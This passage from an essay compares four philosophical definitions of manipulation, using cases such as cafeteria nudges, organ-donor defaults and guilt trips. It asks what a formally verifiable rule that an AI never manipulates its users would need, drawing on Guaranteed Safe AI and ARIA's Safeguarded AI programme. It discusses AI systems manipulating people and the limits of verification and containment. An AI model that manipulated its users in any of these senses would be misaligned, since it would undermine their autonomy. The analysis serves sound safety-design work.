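# How Rival Definitions of Manipulation Judge Nudges, Defaults and Emotional Appeals

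## Nudges, manipulation and what a checkable definition needs

Manipulation is a way of influencing what another person believes, wants, feels or does. The word usually carries disapproval. Writers on ethics tend to place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers the target (the person being influenced) reasons and leaves the decision to them, and coercion, which uses threats or makes the consequences of refusing so bad that no sensible person would refuse. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya out of her plans and will not use force. He can still charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, or make her doubt her own judgement.

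Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this picture in their 1986 book on informed consent. It places influence on a scale of pressure, with no pressure at the persuasion end, the most at the coercion end, and manipulation in between. For example, a doctor might let a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient still doubts that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms. The doctor hasn't persuaded the patient with arguments, and the patient could still have refused, though it would have been awkward.

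Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is too broad. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Noggle: dressing up for a job interview. Wearing a suit is not an argument, since one day's clothes tell the panel very little about how the candidate dresses on other days. It isn't a threat either, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulation. This matters to the AI designers Klenk is writing for, because a rule based on the broad definition would forbid far too much. Calling the suit harmless manipulation doesn't solve the problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we would still need to explain what separates the harmless kind from the other kind.

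### Nudges and defaults

Much of the argument about where manipulation begins concerns nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for changes in how a choice is presented that predictably shift behaviour without removing options or much changing their costs. For example, a cafeteria manager can nudge customers towards fruit by moving it to eye level and the cake to a lower shelf, while still selling the cake at the same price.

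A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. A form that registers everyone as an organ donor unless they tick a box to refuse brings in many more registrations than a form on which people must tick a box to agree. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, attribute this to inertia and the mental effort of changing a setting (their sentence swaps the labels "opt-in" and "opt-out", but they describe the same effect).

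Whether the cafeteria manager is manipulating the customers and whether that would be a bad thing to do are separate questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the identification question and the evaluation question. Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving is an interrogator who plays on her emotions until she reveals its location. Most people would say both that he manipulated her and that he was right to. Anyone who defines manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that murder is wrongful homicide, cannot say both. Most philosophers avoid such definitions for roughly this reason. Anyone who hopes to check a machine's behaviour has a further reason to avoid them, because a definition that includes "wrongful" cannot be applied until the ethics is settled.

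Only identification is at issue here. If a definition classes the fruit display as manipulative, that is not yet a complaint about the display.

### What a verifier needs

The choice of definition matters when someone has to design a product around it. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that reads its user's recent purchases and tells the user, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." A designer who defines manipulation as hidden influence might well allow the message, because the rebuke is obvious to the user, but a designer who defines it as social pressure would not. They would probably build different products, and each could sincerely call their own non-manipulative.

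If the designer wants a proof, they start with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "The assistant never manipulates its users" is a specification only if "manipulates" is a predicate, a condition that is either true or false of each case. A usable predicate has stated inputs, which are the facts about a case that anyone must supply before applying it. It always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The designer also needs a model of the system and of the person using it, because the proof has to cover conversations that have not happened yet.

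The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with seventeen authors. Their complaint is that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI and its testers examined ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. For systems that could do serious damage, the paper asks developers to supply a quantitative guarantee instead. Its formal definition has four parts:

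- A policy, π, is the AI system. It takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may decline to put exact odds on some things.
- A specification, ψ, assigns to each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1.
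- A verifier computes or estimates that number. The system passes if the result falls within a range fixed in advance.

ψ would have to include a definition of "manipulative". Let M(c) be true when the influence c is manipulative. ψ(π, m) could then be the lowest probability, across everything the world model allows, that a conversation contains no c for which M(c) is true. This ψ is undefined until someone writes down a definition of M, however good the world model and the verifier are.

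M also determines how much about the person the model must represent. A model that predicts what customers buy is enough if M is a predicate about purchases, but useless if M is about what customers notice. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. They suggest listing a class of ways someone might react and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, instead of trying to predict what the person will do. This helps when we are unsure how people will react, but it doesn't help us decide which reactions count as the result of manipulation.

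The paper acknowledges that specifications are hard to write for conversation. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, checking its compliance depends on endless facts about the world. If it must only avoid advice it "believes" to be harmful, the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of the system. "Harm" is also vague at the edges. Using an easier stand-in is risky, because a measure that tracks harm well in normal use can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against that measure. The paper ranks specifications on a scale from 0 (none at all) to 7 (everything people might want, in every context). A plain English instruction that another opaque model must interpret, such as "Do not manipulate the user", sits at level 2.

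The paper's appendix shows most clearly what a more checkable definition needs. It sketches a formal definition of harm, under which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a baseline and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Applying the definition requires a causal model of the situation, a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a baseline that represents what is normal in that context. Suppose a piece of advice leads to an outcome worth 0.3, and different advice would have led to 0.6. The advice was harmful if the baseline is 0.5, but not if it is 0.2. The formula therefore gives one answer per case, but only once someone has chosen the baseline. The paper describes the definition as only a starting point. Definitions of manipulation also contain hidden choices of this kind, and much of the work of making them checkable is finding those choices.

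### What became of the framework

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area and cited the paper. The largest practical attempt is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One aim of its original thesis, from early 2024, was to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

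ARIA has since changed that plan, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, dropping a planned funding round for computer-controlled physical systems and putting cybersecurity first. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann attributes the change to AI advancing faster than the programme expected and to timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents produce formal proofs at scale. Its list of possible applications ranges from operating-system kernels to vaccine supply chains but does not include conversation with people.

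The omission was deliberate. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme and co-wrote the 2024 paper, had already answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She defended the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but did not think it promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety in it seems intractable. For systems capable of exploiting human psychology, she proposed containment, in which the system releases verified results and does not deal with people directly. A commenter asked how one would write a specification that an AI will not exploit human psychology, which is nearly the same question as what M should be.

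Other critics focus on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the framework only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. The objection is fair, but manipulation presents an earlier obstacle. Even with a perfect model of the user, the verifier could not determine whether something was manipulative without a definition of manipulation.

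This becomes more pressing as proofs get easier to produce. Ammann observes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must audit those. She wants aids for this work, including tools that find edge cases and counterexamples.

### Separating two definitions with one case

Programmers have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user meant and what a program does. The lightest remedy he describes is a test that distinguishes between likely misreadings of a request. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest using AI to generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. The same method can be applied to definitions of manipulation with little change.

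If a case c satisfies one definition of manipulation, M₁, but not another, M₂, then the definitions differ, whatever anyone feels about c. Even if we prove that a system never does anything satisfying M₂, it could still do c, which is manipulation in the sense of M₁. Finding cases where two definitions agree doesn't prove them equivalent unless those cases cover everything the system could do.

The interview suit separates two definitions. Let M₁ be "influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion" and M₂ be "pressure that falls short of coercion". The suit satisfies M₁ but not M₂. A proof that an assistant never pressures its users therefore doesn't show that it never influences them as a good suit would, for example through a confident and polished tone. A proof that M₁ is absent does rule out M₂, because on the scale described above any pressure short of coercion is also neither persuasion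 nor coercion. Showing that neither proof can replace the other requires a second case that separates the definitions in the opposite direction.

Philosophers mostly use examples to test a definition against intuition. Used that way, the suit counts against the wide definition because calling it manipulation sounds wrong. Here we use a case to test one definition against another, and the result holds even for a reader who has no opinion about suits. But this method cannot show which definition is right.

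A checkable definition also needs cases described in enough detail. Its verdict may depend on whether a sign in the cafeteria explains the layout, or whether the manager knows what eye-level shelving does. If the description leaves this out, the verdict is "undetermined", and the remedy is to add the missing detail and apply the definition again.

Each of the four definitions compared here requires a different input. The covert-influence account depends on whether the target is aware of the influence or could easily become aware of it, and the bypassing-reason account depends on whether the influence passes through the target's deliberation. The trickery account depends on whether the influencer regards the belief or feeling it is trying to produce as faulty, while the norm-deviation account depends on whether that belief or feeling is actually faulty. Some philosophers doubt that any definition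 can capture manipulation, but a proof still requires one.

The four cases are ordinary. In the first, a registry treats everyone who does nothing as an organ donor. In the second, a cigarette packet carries a vivid and entirely accurate photograph of a diseased lung. In the third, someone asks an app to steer them away from late-night shopping, or learns that it has been doing so and approves. In the fourth, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses one of his tactics to hold her to her decision.

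## Manipulation as hidden influence and as bypassed reasoning

The covert-influence account and the bypassing-reason account both define manipulation by what happens in the target's mind. They often classify cases the same way, but each can count an influence as manipulative when the other does not.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known version of the covert-influence account. Susser and his colleagues wanted to help policymakers identify practices like those alleged in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which critics accused a data firm of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their "inner demons". They argue that manipulation is hidden influence. An influence is hidden if the target is not conscious of it and could not easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

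Without the condition that the target couldn't easily discover the influence, the definition would cover every influence people ignore. A commuter who ignores a poster could tell at a glance what it was for, so her inattention doesn't make it manipulative.

On this view, persuasion and coercion are both open. Someone who hands over her purse at gunpoint has lost her other options, but she knows why she is doing it. Victims of manipulation find out only afterwards, if at all, and then feel that someone has used them. One way to manipulate is to deceive, as when someone who wants a partner to clean the house lies that their mother is coming to visit. A manipulator can also work without creating a false belief, by using subtle temptation or a known bias such as the tendency to follow the crowd, as long as the target is not conscious of the strategy.

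The full definition also requires that the influence be intentional and that it exploit some weakness in how people decide. Susser and colleagues use the weakness clause, along with hiddenness, to sort nudges. They count nutrition labels as non-manipulative because the labels are in plain view and help people to reflect. The fruit display in the cafeteria is "plausibly manipulative", though perhaps justified, because it is meant to work outside customers' awareness and relies on a bias. A verifier who adopted the full definition would also have to show that the influence was intentional and exploited a weakness, but the awareness clause distinguishes this account from its rivals.

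Political theorists had a similar idea much earlier. Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, wanted to explain why the concept mattered to democratic theory. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sets out Ware's four conditions for saying that A manipulated B:

- A's intervention changes what B wants or chooses, or B's reasons for choosing it.
- A restricts B's alternatives or "structures" them, for instance by withholding information.
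- B does not know about, or does not understand, the ways in which A affects the choice.
- People would normally hold someone in A's position responsible for the results.

Ware applied the knowledge condition strictly. Parents sometimes complain that a small child knows how to manipulate them. Ware replied that if they understood what the child was doing, the child may have blackmailed them but did not manipulate them, and that they can't escape responsibility for giving in by calling it manipulation.

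### What has to be hidden

"Hidden" is incomplete until someone says what is hidden. We can write the condition with an open slot, x:

An influence x is hidden, written H(x), if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to find out what was affecting the decision.

The hidden element could be the fact of influence (someone is trying to affect my choice), its mechanism (how the attempt works on me) or the intent behind it (what that person really wants). Klenk mentions another candidate, the way the influence was produced. On that version, any AI-written message without a label could count as manipulation.

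Ware's wording covers both the fact of the influence and its mechanism. Susser and colleagues' word "strategy" could mean the mechanism, the intent or both. The hidden-intent version is older than Ware's paper. Ware associates it with a tradition that includes the political scientist David Easton, and names the sociologist Dennis Wrong as a then-recent follower. Its defenders since then include the philosopher Radim Bělohrad, who holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Whitfield's definition in *On the concept of political manipulation* (2022) requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. He gives the example of a lobbying group that prints its marketing material to look like utility bills.

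Whether a message counts as manipulative can depend on x, the thing that must be hidden. Suppose a savings app shows Priya a true message: "Most people your age saved £200 last month." She can see that someone wrote it to get her to save, and she knows that the bank behind the app earns a fee on each deposit. She doesn't know that people tend to move towards whatever figure they hear is normal, which is why the designers chose those words. The message is then manipulative only if x is the mechanism. Suppose instead that she has read about this tendency and recognises it here, but thinks a charity runs the app and doesn't know about the fee. The message is then manipulative only if x is the intent. If x is the fact of influence, the message isn't manipulative in either version.

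So if a developer proved that users always know when the app is trying to influence them, that wouldn't show that users know the mechanism or the intent behind it. Proving that users always understand the mechanism would show more, because nobody can understand how an influence works on them without knowing that it exists. But it still wouldn't show that they know the intent, as the second version of Priya's case demonstrates.

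### Influence in plain sight

The usual objection to the covert-influence account is that a lot of manipulation is obvious. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects examples from other philosophers. In Anne Barnhill's example, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. In Moti Gorin's example, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other keeps drinking in front of her and offering her drinks, and he doesn't hide his aim.

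Klenk elsewhere cites an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies before a viewing. Buyers may know why it smells that way and still want the house more. He also mentions the "roach motel", a subscription so tedious to cancel that people give up, usually knowing full well what the company is doing.

Nagging is harder still for the hidden-influence account to explain, because it works only if the target notices it. Saying that the manipulator's intent is what must be hidden doesn't help. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a teenager who nags for a new phone wants a new phone, and the parent knows it. Whitfield sometimes falls back on the weaker claim that the manipulator needs only "plausible deniability". Noggle asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible it must be.

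Defenders have several answers. Susser and colleagues suspect that most open guilt-trippers and tempters are trying, and failing, to hide what they are doing. That may be true of Janice's father, but a child shouting for ice cream in a supermarket isn't trying to hide anything.

Bělohrad grants that victims sometimes see through a manipulator, but he thinks what matters is whether the manipulator could state her aim outright. Cohen (2023) disputes this test in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*. A mother who wants her daughter to feel guilty has to act hurt, and the act can work even if the daughter sees what is going on. If the mother only announced that she could act hurt, she would leave out the act that produces the guilt. Some influences also work after they are fully explained. In trials of "open-label" placebos, doctors tell patients that the pills are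 placebos, and there is growing evidence that the pills still help.

Bělohrad also argues that influence should be called coercion if the target sees it and still cannot resist it. Cohen thinks this leads to absurd results. An unfaithful husband could escape all blame by proving that the other woman had seduced him openly. Drug companies send attractive sales representatives to doctors who know why they have come. The visits are evidently profitable, but it would be strange to say that the representatives coerced anyone.

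I find the open cases convincing evidence of how people use the word "manipulation", but they don't settle whether a designer should use it that way.

Klenk also has an objection that doesn't depend on such examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, an influence that the target notices isn't manipulation. Suppose a car salesman asks a buyer to imagine her colleagues' faces when they see her in the more expensive model, and she realises what he is doing. On this definition he hasn't manipulated her, though he would have manipulated a less alert customer by saying the same thing. Klenk thinks that whether the salesman is manipulating her should depend mainly on what he does. He also worries that the definition shifts responsibility to victims, who could have prevented the manipulation by paying attention, and that it will tempt governments to educate the public when they should be regulating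 companies.

One way to avoid this problem is to define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. Klenk says that Susser and colleagues explicitly reject this definition, but their paper is less clear-cut. They call attempted covertness "central to manipulation" and say that the manipulator has succeeded only if the target remains unaware. Likewise, if I see through your lie, you have still lied, but you haven't deceived me. So a definition that depends on the target's awareness isn't absurd, but it is inconvenient for a specification, because a designer controls what the system does and has much less control over how alert its users are.

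Klenk concedes that hiddenness solves a real problem, since without it manipulation is hard to distinguish from coercion. If the target willingly goes along with an open influence, it is unclear what has gone wrong. If she does not go along willingly, the influence starts to look like force. Cohen's sales representatives suggest that some open influence falls between these two cases, but his examples don't establish the boundaries.

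The covert-influence account also covers too much. A patient under anaesthetic is unaware of the nurse assisting with the operation, but nobody thinks the nurse is manipulating him. Requiring that the influence exploit a weakness might exclude this case, but requiring only that it be hidden does not.

### Bypassed reasoning

Subliminal advertising is the standard example of an influence that bypasses reason. In the imagined case, a message reading "Drink Coke" flashes on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and viewers then buy Coke without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work this well. The example still illustrates the strict reading of bypassing, on which an influence produces behaviour without any deliberation. Hypnosis and conditioning, as films portray them, would also bypass reason in this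 sense.

Very little else would count as manipulation on this definition. None of the tactics on the encyclopedia's opening list, from charm to emotional blackmail, bypasses Tonya's reasoning entirely. When Irving threatens to sulk, she considers what his sulking would be like and decides accordingly.

On a loose reading, an influence bypasses reason if it brings anything non-rational into the decision. The philosopher Joseph Raz's statement that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" fits this reading. Guilt trips then count as manipulation, but so do wearing a suit to a job interview and asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. Whether emotional appeals count depends on a separate, unsettled dispute about whether an emotion can itself be a reason.

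A middle reading is that manipulation bypasses *conscious* reasoning. The simplest way to do that is to escape notice, so this reading leads back to the idea of manipulation as hidden influence.

The bypassing idea becomes easier to apply if we treat it as a claim about causes. Let X be the influence, D the target's deliberation and Y the choice. X might change Y by changing D, or it might change Y by some other route. To tell these apart, hold D fixed and see whether X still makes a difference. The influence bypasses deliberation, at least partly, if for some d

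P(Y | do(X = 1), do(D = d)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = 0), do(D = d)),

where "do" means that we set the value ourselves and don't simply wait for it to occur.

This version of the cafeteria example uses invented numbers. D represents whether a customer has thought about the options and concluded that fruit is better.

| | Customers who conclude in favour of fruit | Share of them who take fruit | Share of the others who take fruit | All customers who take fruit |
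|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit on the low shelf | 30% | 80% | 20% | 38% |
| Fruit at eye level | 40% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Low shelf plus a nutrition leaflet | 60% | 80% | 20% | 56% |

Moving the fruit to eye level adds 22 percentage points. Holding deliberation fixed means keeping the share who favour fruit at 30% but using the eye-level figures for what people then do, which gives 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. So 17 of the 22 points remain. The other 5 come from customers who thought differently, perhaps because the fruit caught their eye. The leaflet adds 18 points, all of which disappear when the share is held at 30%, because the leaflet works only by changing people's conclusions.

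Anyone applying this test must first decide how much of the effect has to remain for an influence to count as manipulative. The fruit display is manipulative on the loose reading, which requires only some of the effect to remain, but not on the strict reading, which requires all of it.

Whether the guilt trip counts as bypassing also depends on what D includes. If D includes everything that goes through a person's mind, including feelings, then Janice's guilt is part of her deliberation, and her father's pleading has no further effect once we hold D fixed. If D includes only the reasons she considers, the pleading can change her choice while D stays the same, so the guilt trip counts as bypassing.

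The test also shows that hidden influence and bypassed reasoning can each occur without the other. If a buyer knows why a house smells of cookies, the influence isn't hidden, but the smell can still raise her offer without adding to her reasons for buying the house. A leaflet full of convincing lies could produce the same row of numbers as the accurate one. It would influence customers in a way they didn't understand, but entirely through their deliberation. A proof that a system never uses hidden influence therefore doesn't show that it never bypasses reason, or vice versa.

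### Innocent shortcuts and intact reasoning

Many harmless influences bypass deliberation. A stranger in a station uniform tells you that your train leaves from platform 4, and you go there. Klenk points out that people often accept testimony at face value because they think well of the source, without consciously weighing it. Useful rules of thumb also bypass deliberation. Someone guessing which of two foreign cities is larger will often do well to choose the one she has heard of, because larger cities tend to be better known. If D means conscious weighing, prompting her to use this rule bypasses her deliberation, but it doesn't look like manipulation.

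A defender could reply that well-founded trust is a form of reasoning even when it is quick. That seems right about the man in uniform. But a swindler in a stolen uniform would rely on the same trust, and his influence would also pass through D, so broadening D makes the definition miss more cases of manipulation.

Gorin's challenge goes further, because it applies even when the target reasons slowly and well. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. Roughly, an influence tracks reasons if it would push the target a different way when the reasons pointed a different way. Suppose a salesman gives a customer a sound argument for buying a particular fridge. He uses it because he knows from his figures that it sells fridges,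 and he would have used it even if it had been unsound. The customer checks the argument, finds nothing wrong with it and buys the fridge. Nothing has bypassed her deliberation, so if the salesman manipulated her, the fault lies in how he chose what to say.

Supporters of the covert-influence account can accept most of this. Susser and colleagues already say that a liar can prompt "a rational decision premised on false beliefs", so their account doesn't require the target's reasoning to fail. Supporters of the hidden-intent version could add that the salesman was posing as an adviser.

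This case is harder for the bypassing theorist to explain. One reply is that the customer thought about the fridge but not about whether to trust the salesman, so the salesman bypassed the customer's deliberation about trust. That may explain this case, but it also implies that nearly all trust involves bypassing.

Others still link manipulation to reason but drop the word "bypass". Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators *use* our ability to respond to reasons to get us to do something we lack good reason to do, or to do the right thing for the wrong reason, so his version doesn't require non-rational means. The encyclopedia's objection to this whole group is that there are many kinds of reasons. Suppose a charity worker gets someone to give away more than she can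 comfortably afford. Her choice may have tracked moral reasons very well, but it didn't track reasons of self-interest. Anyone who wanted to check a system against Gorin's definition would first have to choose which kind of reasons to use as the standard.

Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* describes a case that is awkward even for Gorin's account. The influencer persuades someone of a claim that he believes is true and well supported, but leaves out a true fact that the target might wrongly take as evidence against it. For example, a doctor recommending a vaccine might not mention a cluster of illnesses that statisticians have traced to chance. The patient's reasoning is intact, and the doctor's advice seems to track the reasons quite closely. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". The covert-influence account could explain the label, since the patient doesn't know that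 the doctor has selected the evidence, but the fixed-deliberation test would not count the case as manipulation.

### What a verifier would have to observe

A verifier applying the covert-influence account needs to know what the target is aware of, which is not a property of the message. Priya's savings message could be manipulative when she reads it and harmless when her better-informed sister does. A proof would have to cover a whole class of users. It would also need a threshold for "easily", since a user might be able to discover the influence with one tap or only with an afternoon's research. Asking users what they noticed is of limited help because the question itself draws their attention to the influence. If x is the intent, the verifier also needs evidence about the influencer.

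The bypassing-reason account requires evidence about how an influence works through the target's thinking. In the cafeteria, an experimenter could move the fruit on randomly chosen days and measure the 22-point effect directly, but she couldn't randomly assign how customers deliberate. She could compare customers who reported the same conclusions, but hunger might affect both how carefully people think and what they pick up. Unless she measured hunger, she could get the split between 17 and 5 points wrong. To prove the split, she would have to assume that she hadn't missed any such factor, and she would need support for that assumption.

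Disclosure shows why the two kinds of evidence can't substitute for each other. Suppose the manager puts up a sign: "We put the fruit here because people tend to take what is at eye level, and we'd like you to eat more of it." Customers who read and understand it know that the placement influences them, how it works and what the manager intends. But the 17-point effect might not change, and experiments on disclosed defaults test whether effects persist in this way.

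## Manipulation as trickery and as departure from norms

A customer could read the cafeteria manager's sign, understand exactly how the display influences her, and still come away with a false belief about the cake. The trickery and norm-deviation accounts both concern errors like this. They define manipulation by the state of mind the target ends up in, or the one the influencer wanted her to end up in, regardless of whether she noticed the influence or whether it worked through her deliberation.

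Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) is the starting point for both accounts. Noggle wanted to know what some very different cases had in common. A swindler poses as a police officer to get at someone's savings. Satan reminds a fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. An adult sulks until his friend gives in. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's students reportedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, so that he ended up lecturing from the hallway.

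Noggle's answer is that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms, and that manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of them. The norms are roughly these:

- A belief should be true.
- Someone making a decision should attend to all the true facts that bear on it, and to nothing else.
- A desire should match what the person herself believes she has most reason to do.
- An emotion should suit the situation, and should make a fact stand out only as much as the fact matters.

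The norm for attention covers a lot of manipulation that involves no lie, such as when a charity doesn't mention that a very large share of each donation goes on overheads. In Noggle's example of a misplaced emotion, Mary has to cancel a picnic. Some regret would be appropriate, but Paul dislikes her and tries to make Peter angry. Few people have ideal beliefs or feelings, so Noggle adds in a footnote that the manipulator tries to make the target fall *further* short of the ideal than she already does.

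On this view, no method is manipulative in itself. Skinner's students used conditioning as a trick, but a psychologist can use it as therapy by conditioning a patient to want what the patient already thinks is worth wanting.

### Whose standard, and is trying enough?

"Falling short" needs a standard, and people disagree about what is relevant to a decision or how angry an insult should make someone. Noggle considers using the objectively correct standard, the target's own, or the influencer's. He doubts that anyone can write down the correct one. Dunstan (2023) defends a version of Noggle's view in a doctoral thesis, *Manipulation and Influence*, and explains what is wrong with using the target's standard. By that standard, lying to someone who already believes the lie would not be manipulative, because she would still believe what she thinks she should.

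Noggle chooses the influencer's standard, partly to keep manipulation parallel to lying. A person who says something he believes is false has lied, even if the statement turns out to be true. Noggle also wants people to be able to tell whether they are manipulating someone, since he sees little sense in forbidding something people can't tell they are doing.

He defines manipulation as an attempt, too. That is a separate choice, because someone could keep the influencer's standard and still require the attempt to succeed. The trickery and norm-deviation accounts differ on both points. Let *s* be the belief, desire, emotion or focus of attention at issue:

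- **Trickery account:** an influence is manipulative if the influencer tries to make the target adopt *s* and regards *s* as faulty for her.
- **Norm-deviation account:** an influence is manipulative if it makes the target adopt *s* and *s* is in fact faulty.

The philosopher Claudia Mills defended a narrower trickery account in 1995. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says that a manipulator offers bad reasons "disguised as good", knowing that they are bad. Noggle objects that some manipulators offer no reasons at all. Mills and Noggle also differ about omissions. In a case that Dunstan discusses, Bill gives his co-worker Ben true reasons to quit his job, such as the long commute, but keeps quiet about a possible promotion. Mills thinks that people usually have no duty to present both sides. Under Noggle's norm for attention, Bill is manipulating Ben if Bill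 thinks the promotion is relevant and wants Ben to overlook it.

Jason Hanna argued for the objective standard in 2015, but his definition requires the influencer to use non-rational means intentionally. The norm-deviation account uses his standard without that requirement.

Writers often call both accounts "trickery". The encyclopedia does, and Cohen cites Noggle, Hanna and Anne Barnhill together for the view that manipulation causes faulty mental states. A developer who claims to have used "the trickery definition" could therefore mean either account.

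Barnhill, who thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard counts, added a clause in 2014. It requires that the target fall short in a way that is typically against the target's own self-interest, or is likely to be in the present context. In her example, a political adviser thinks that re-election would be good for the president but that he isn't trying hard enough. The president went to Yale and feels a fierce rivalry with Princeton graduates, so the adviser reminds him that his opponent went to Princeton. Barnhill doesn't count this as manipulation, even if the feeling is childish.

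Dunstan replies with the case of someone who persuades a friend who loves conspiracy theories to give up smoking by falsely telling him that nicotine is a government drug for mind control. This looks like manipulation even though it does him good. Barnhill's clause might still cover it, because false beliefs about secret government drugs are typically bad for people. But the friend's belief is also one that stops people smoking, and false beliefs of that kind are typically good for them. Anyone applying the clause has to choose which class of beliefs to consider, and the choice can change whether the lie counts as manipulation.

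### One adviser in four versions

Rosa is wondering whether to open a savings account at a small bank. Her adviser wants her to open it and tells her, "The state guarantees this account." She believes him and opens it. This story has several versions, which differ only in whether the guarantee exists and whether he thinks it does.

| | What the adviser believes | What is true | Trickery account | Norm-deviation account |
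|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken adviser | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Lucky liar | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Successful liar | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Honest adviser | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |

The mistaken adviser has relied on an out-of-date list. The lucky liar thinks that the bank lost its guarantee last year and doesn't know that the bank has since regained it. These cases show that neither account implies the other. A system that provably never tries to produce beliefs it regards as false can still pass on its own errors, and one that provably never leaves anyone with a false belief can still try to lie and fail because it has the facts wrong.

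Rosa reasons the same way in all four versions, so the fixed-deliberation test for bypassing gives the same result each time. The covert-influence account can separate the liars from the others only if it requires the adviser's intent to be hidden.

The table assumes that *s* is Rosa's belief about the guarantee and that the norm for belief is truth, but both assumptions could be different. Rosa also believes that her adviser believes what he told her. In the lucky liar's case this is false, so if it counts, he is manipulative on both accounts. The norm for belief could also be good evidence rather than truth. Rosa had good reason to trust a qualified adviser, so on the norm-deviation account the mistaken adviser would no longer be manipulating her. But neither would the successful liar, which is a strong reason to keep truth as the norm.

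The two accounts also disagree about whether manipulation has to succeed. If Rosa sees through the liar and leaves, he has still acted manipulatively on the trickery account, but not on the norm-deviation account, because she never acquired the false belief.

### Sincere and careless influencers

Hanna argues against the influencer's standard using the example of a sincere cult leader, which Dunstan discusses at length. The leader uses the recruiting tactics cults are known for, short of coercion, and believes they help recruits see the truth. On the trickery account, he seems not to be manipulating anyone.

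Noggle accepts results like this. He says a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't acting manipulatively, though he may be doing something worse. On his view, an advertiser who believes his own advertisement isn't acting manipulatively either, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying.

Dunstan tries to show that the cult leader is manipulative even by Noggle's standard. Cults often practise "love bombing", in which members shower a recruit with affection and withdraw it once she has committed herself. A leader who directs this knows that the affection is exaggerated, so he is knowingly producing a false belief, even if he believes the doctrine. The argument works for tactics that involve pretence, but not for a leader whose followers really do adore every newcomer.

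The objective standard also has the awkward result that some sincere people count as manipulators. Dunstan points out that scholars once honestly taught their apprentices that health depends on a balance of four bodily fluids. On the norm-deviation account, those scholars were manipulators. Religions contradict one another, so some sincere preachers must be manipulators too, whichever religion is right. This is hard to accept as an account of what people mean by the word, but it is less strange as a requirement for a product, since a company might well want its health assistant never to spread false medical claims, sincerely or otherwise.

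Some influencers have no view about whether what they say is true. In another of Dunstan's examples, a busy waiter tells a customer that the vegetable soup is suitable for vegans. He doesn't know whether it is and doesn't care, because he wants to get to the next table. The waiter doesn't regard the customer's new belief as faulty, so Noggle's definition doesn't cover him. The norm-deviation account does, but only because the soup contains butter, which makes the belief false. Dunstan therefore rewrites the trickery account so that an influencer acts manipulatively unless he intends the target not to fall short. The waiter then counts as manipulative whatever is in the soup. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, goes further and bases the whole definition on the influencer's carelessness about whether a method reveals reasons to the target.

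### Pressure without a mistake

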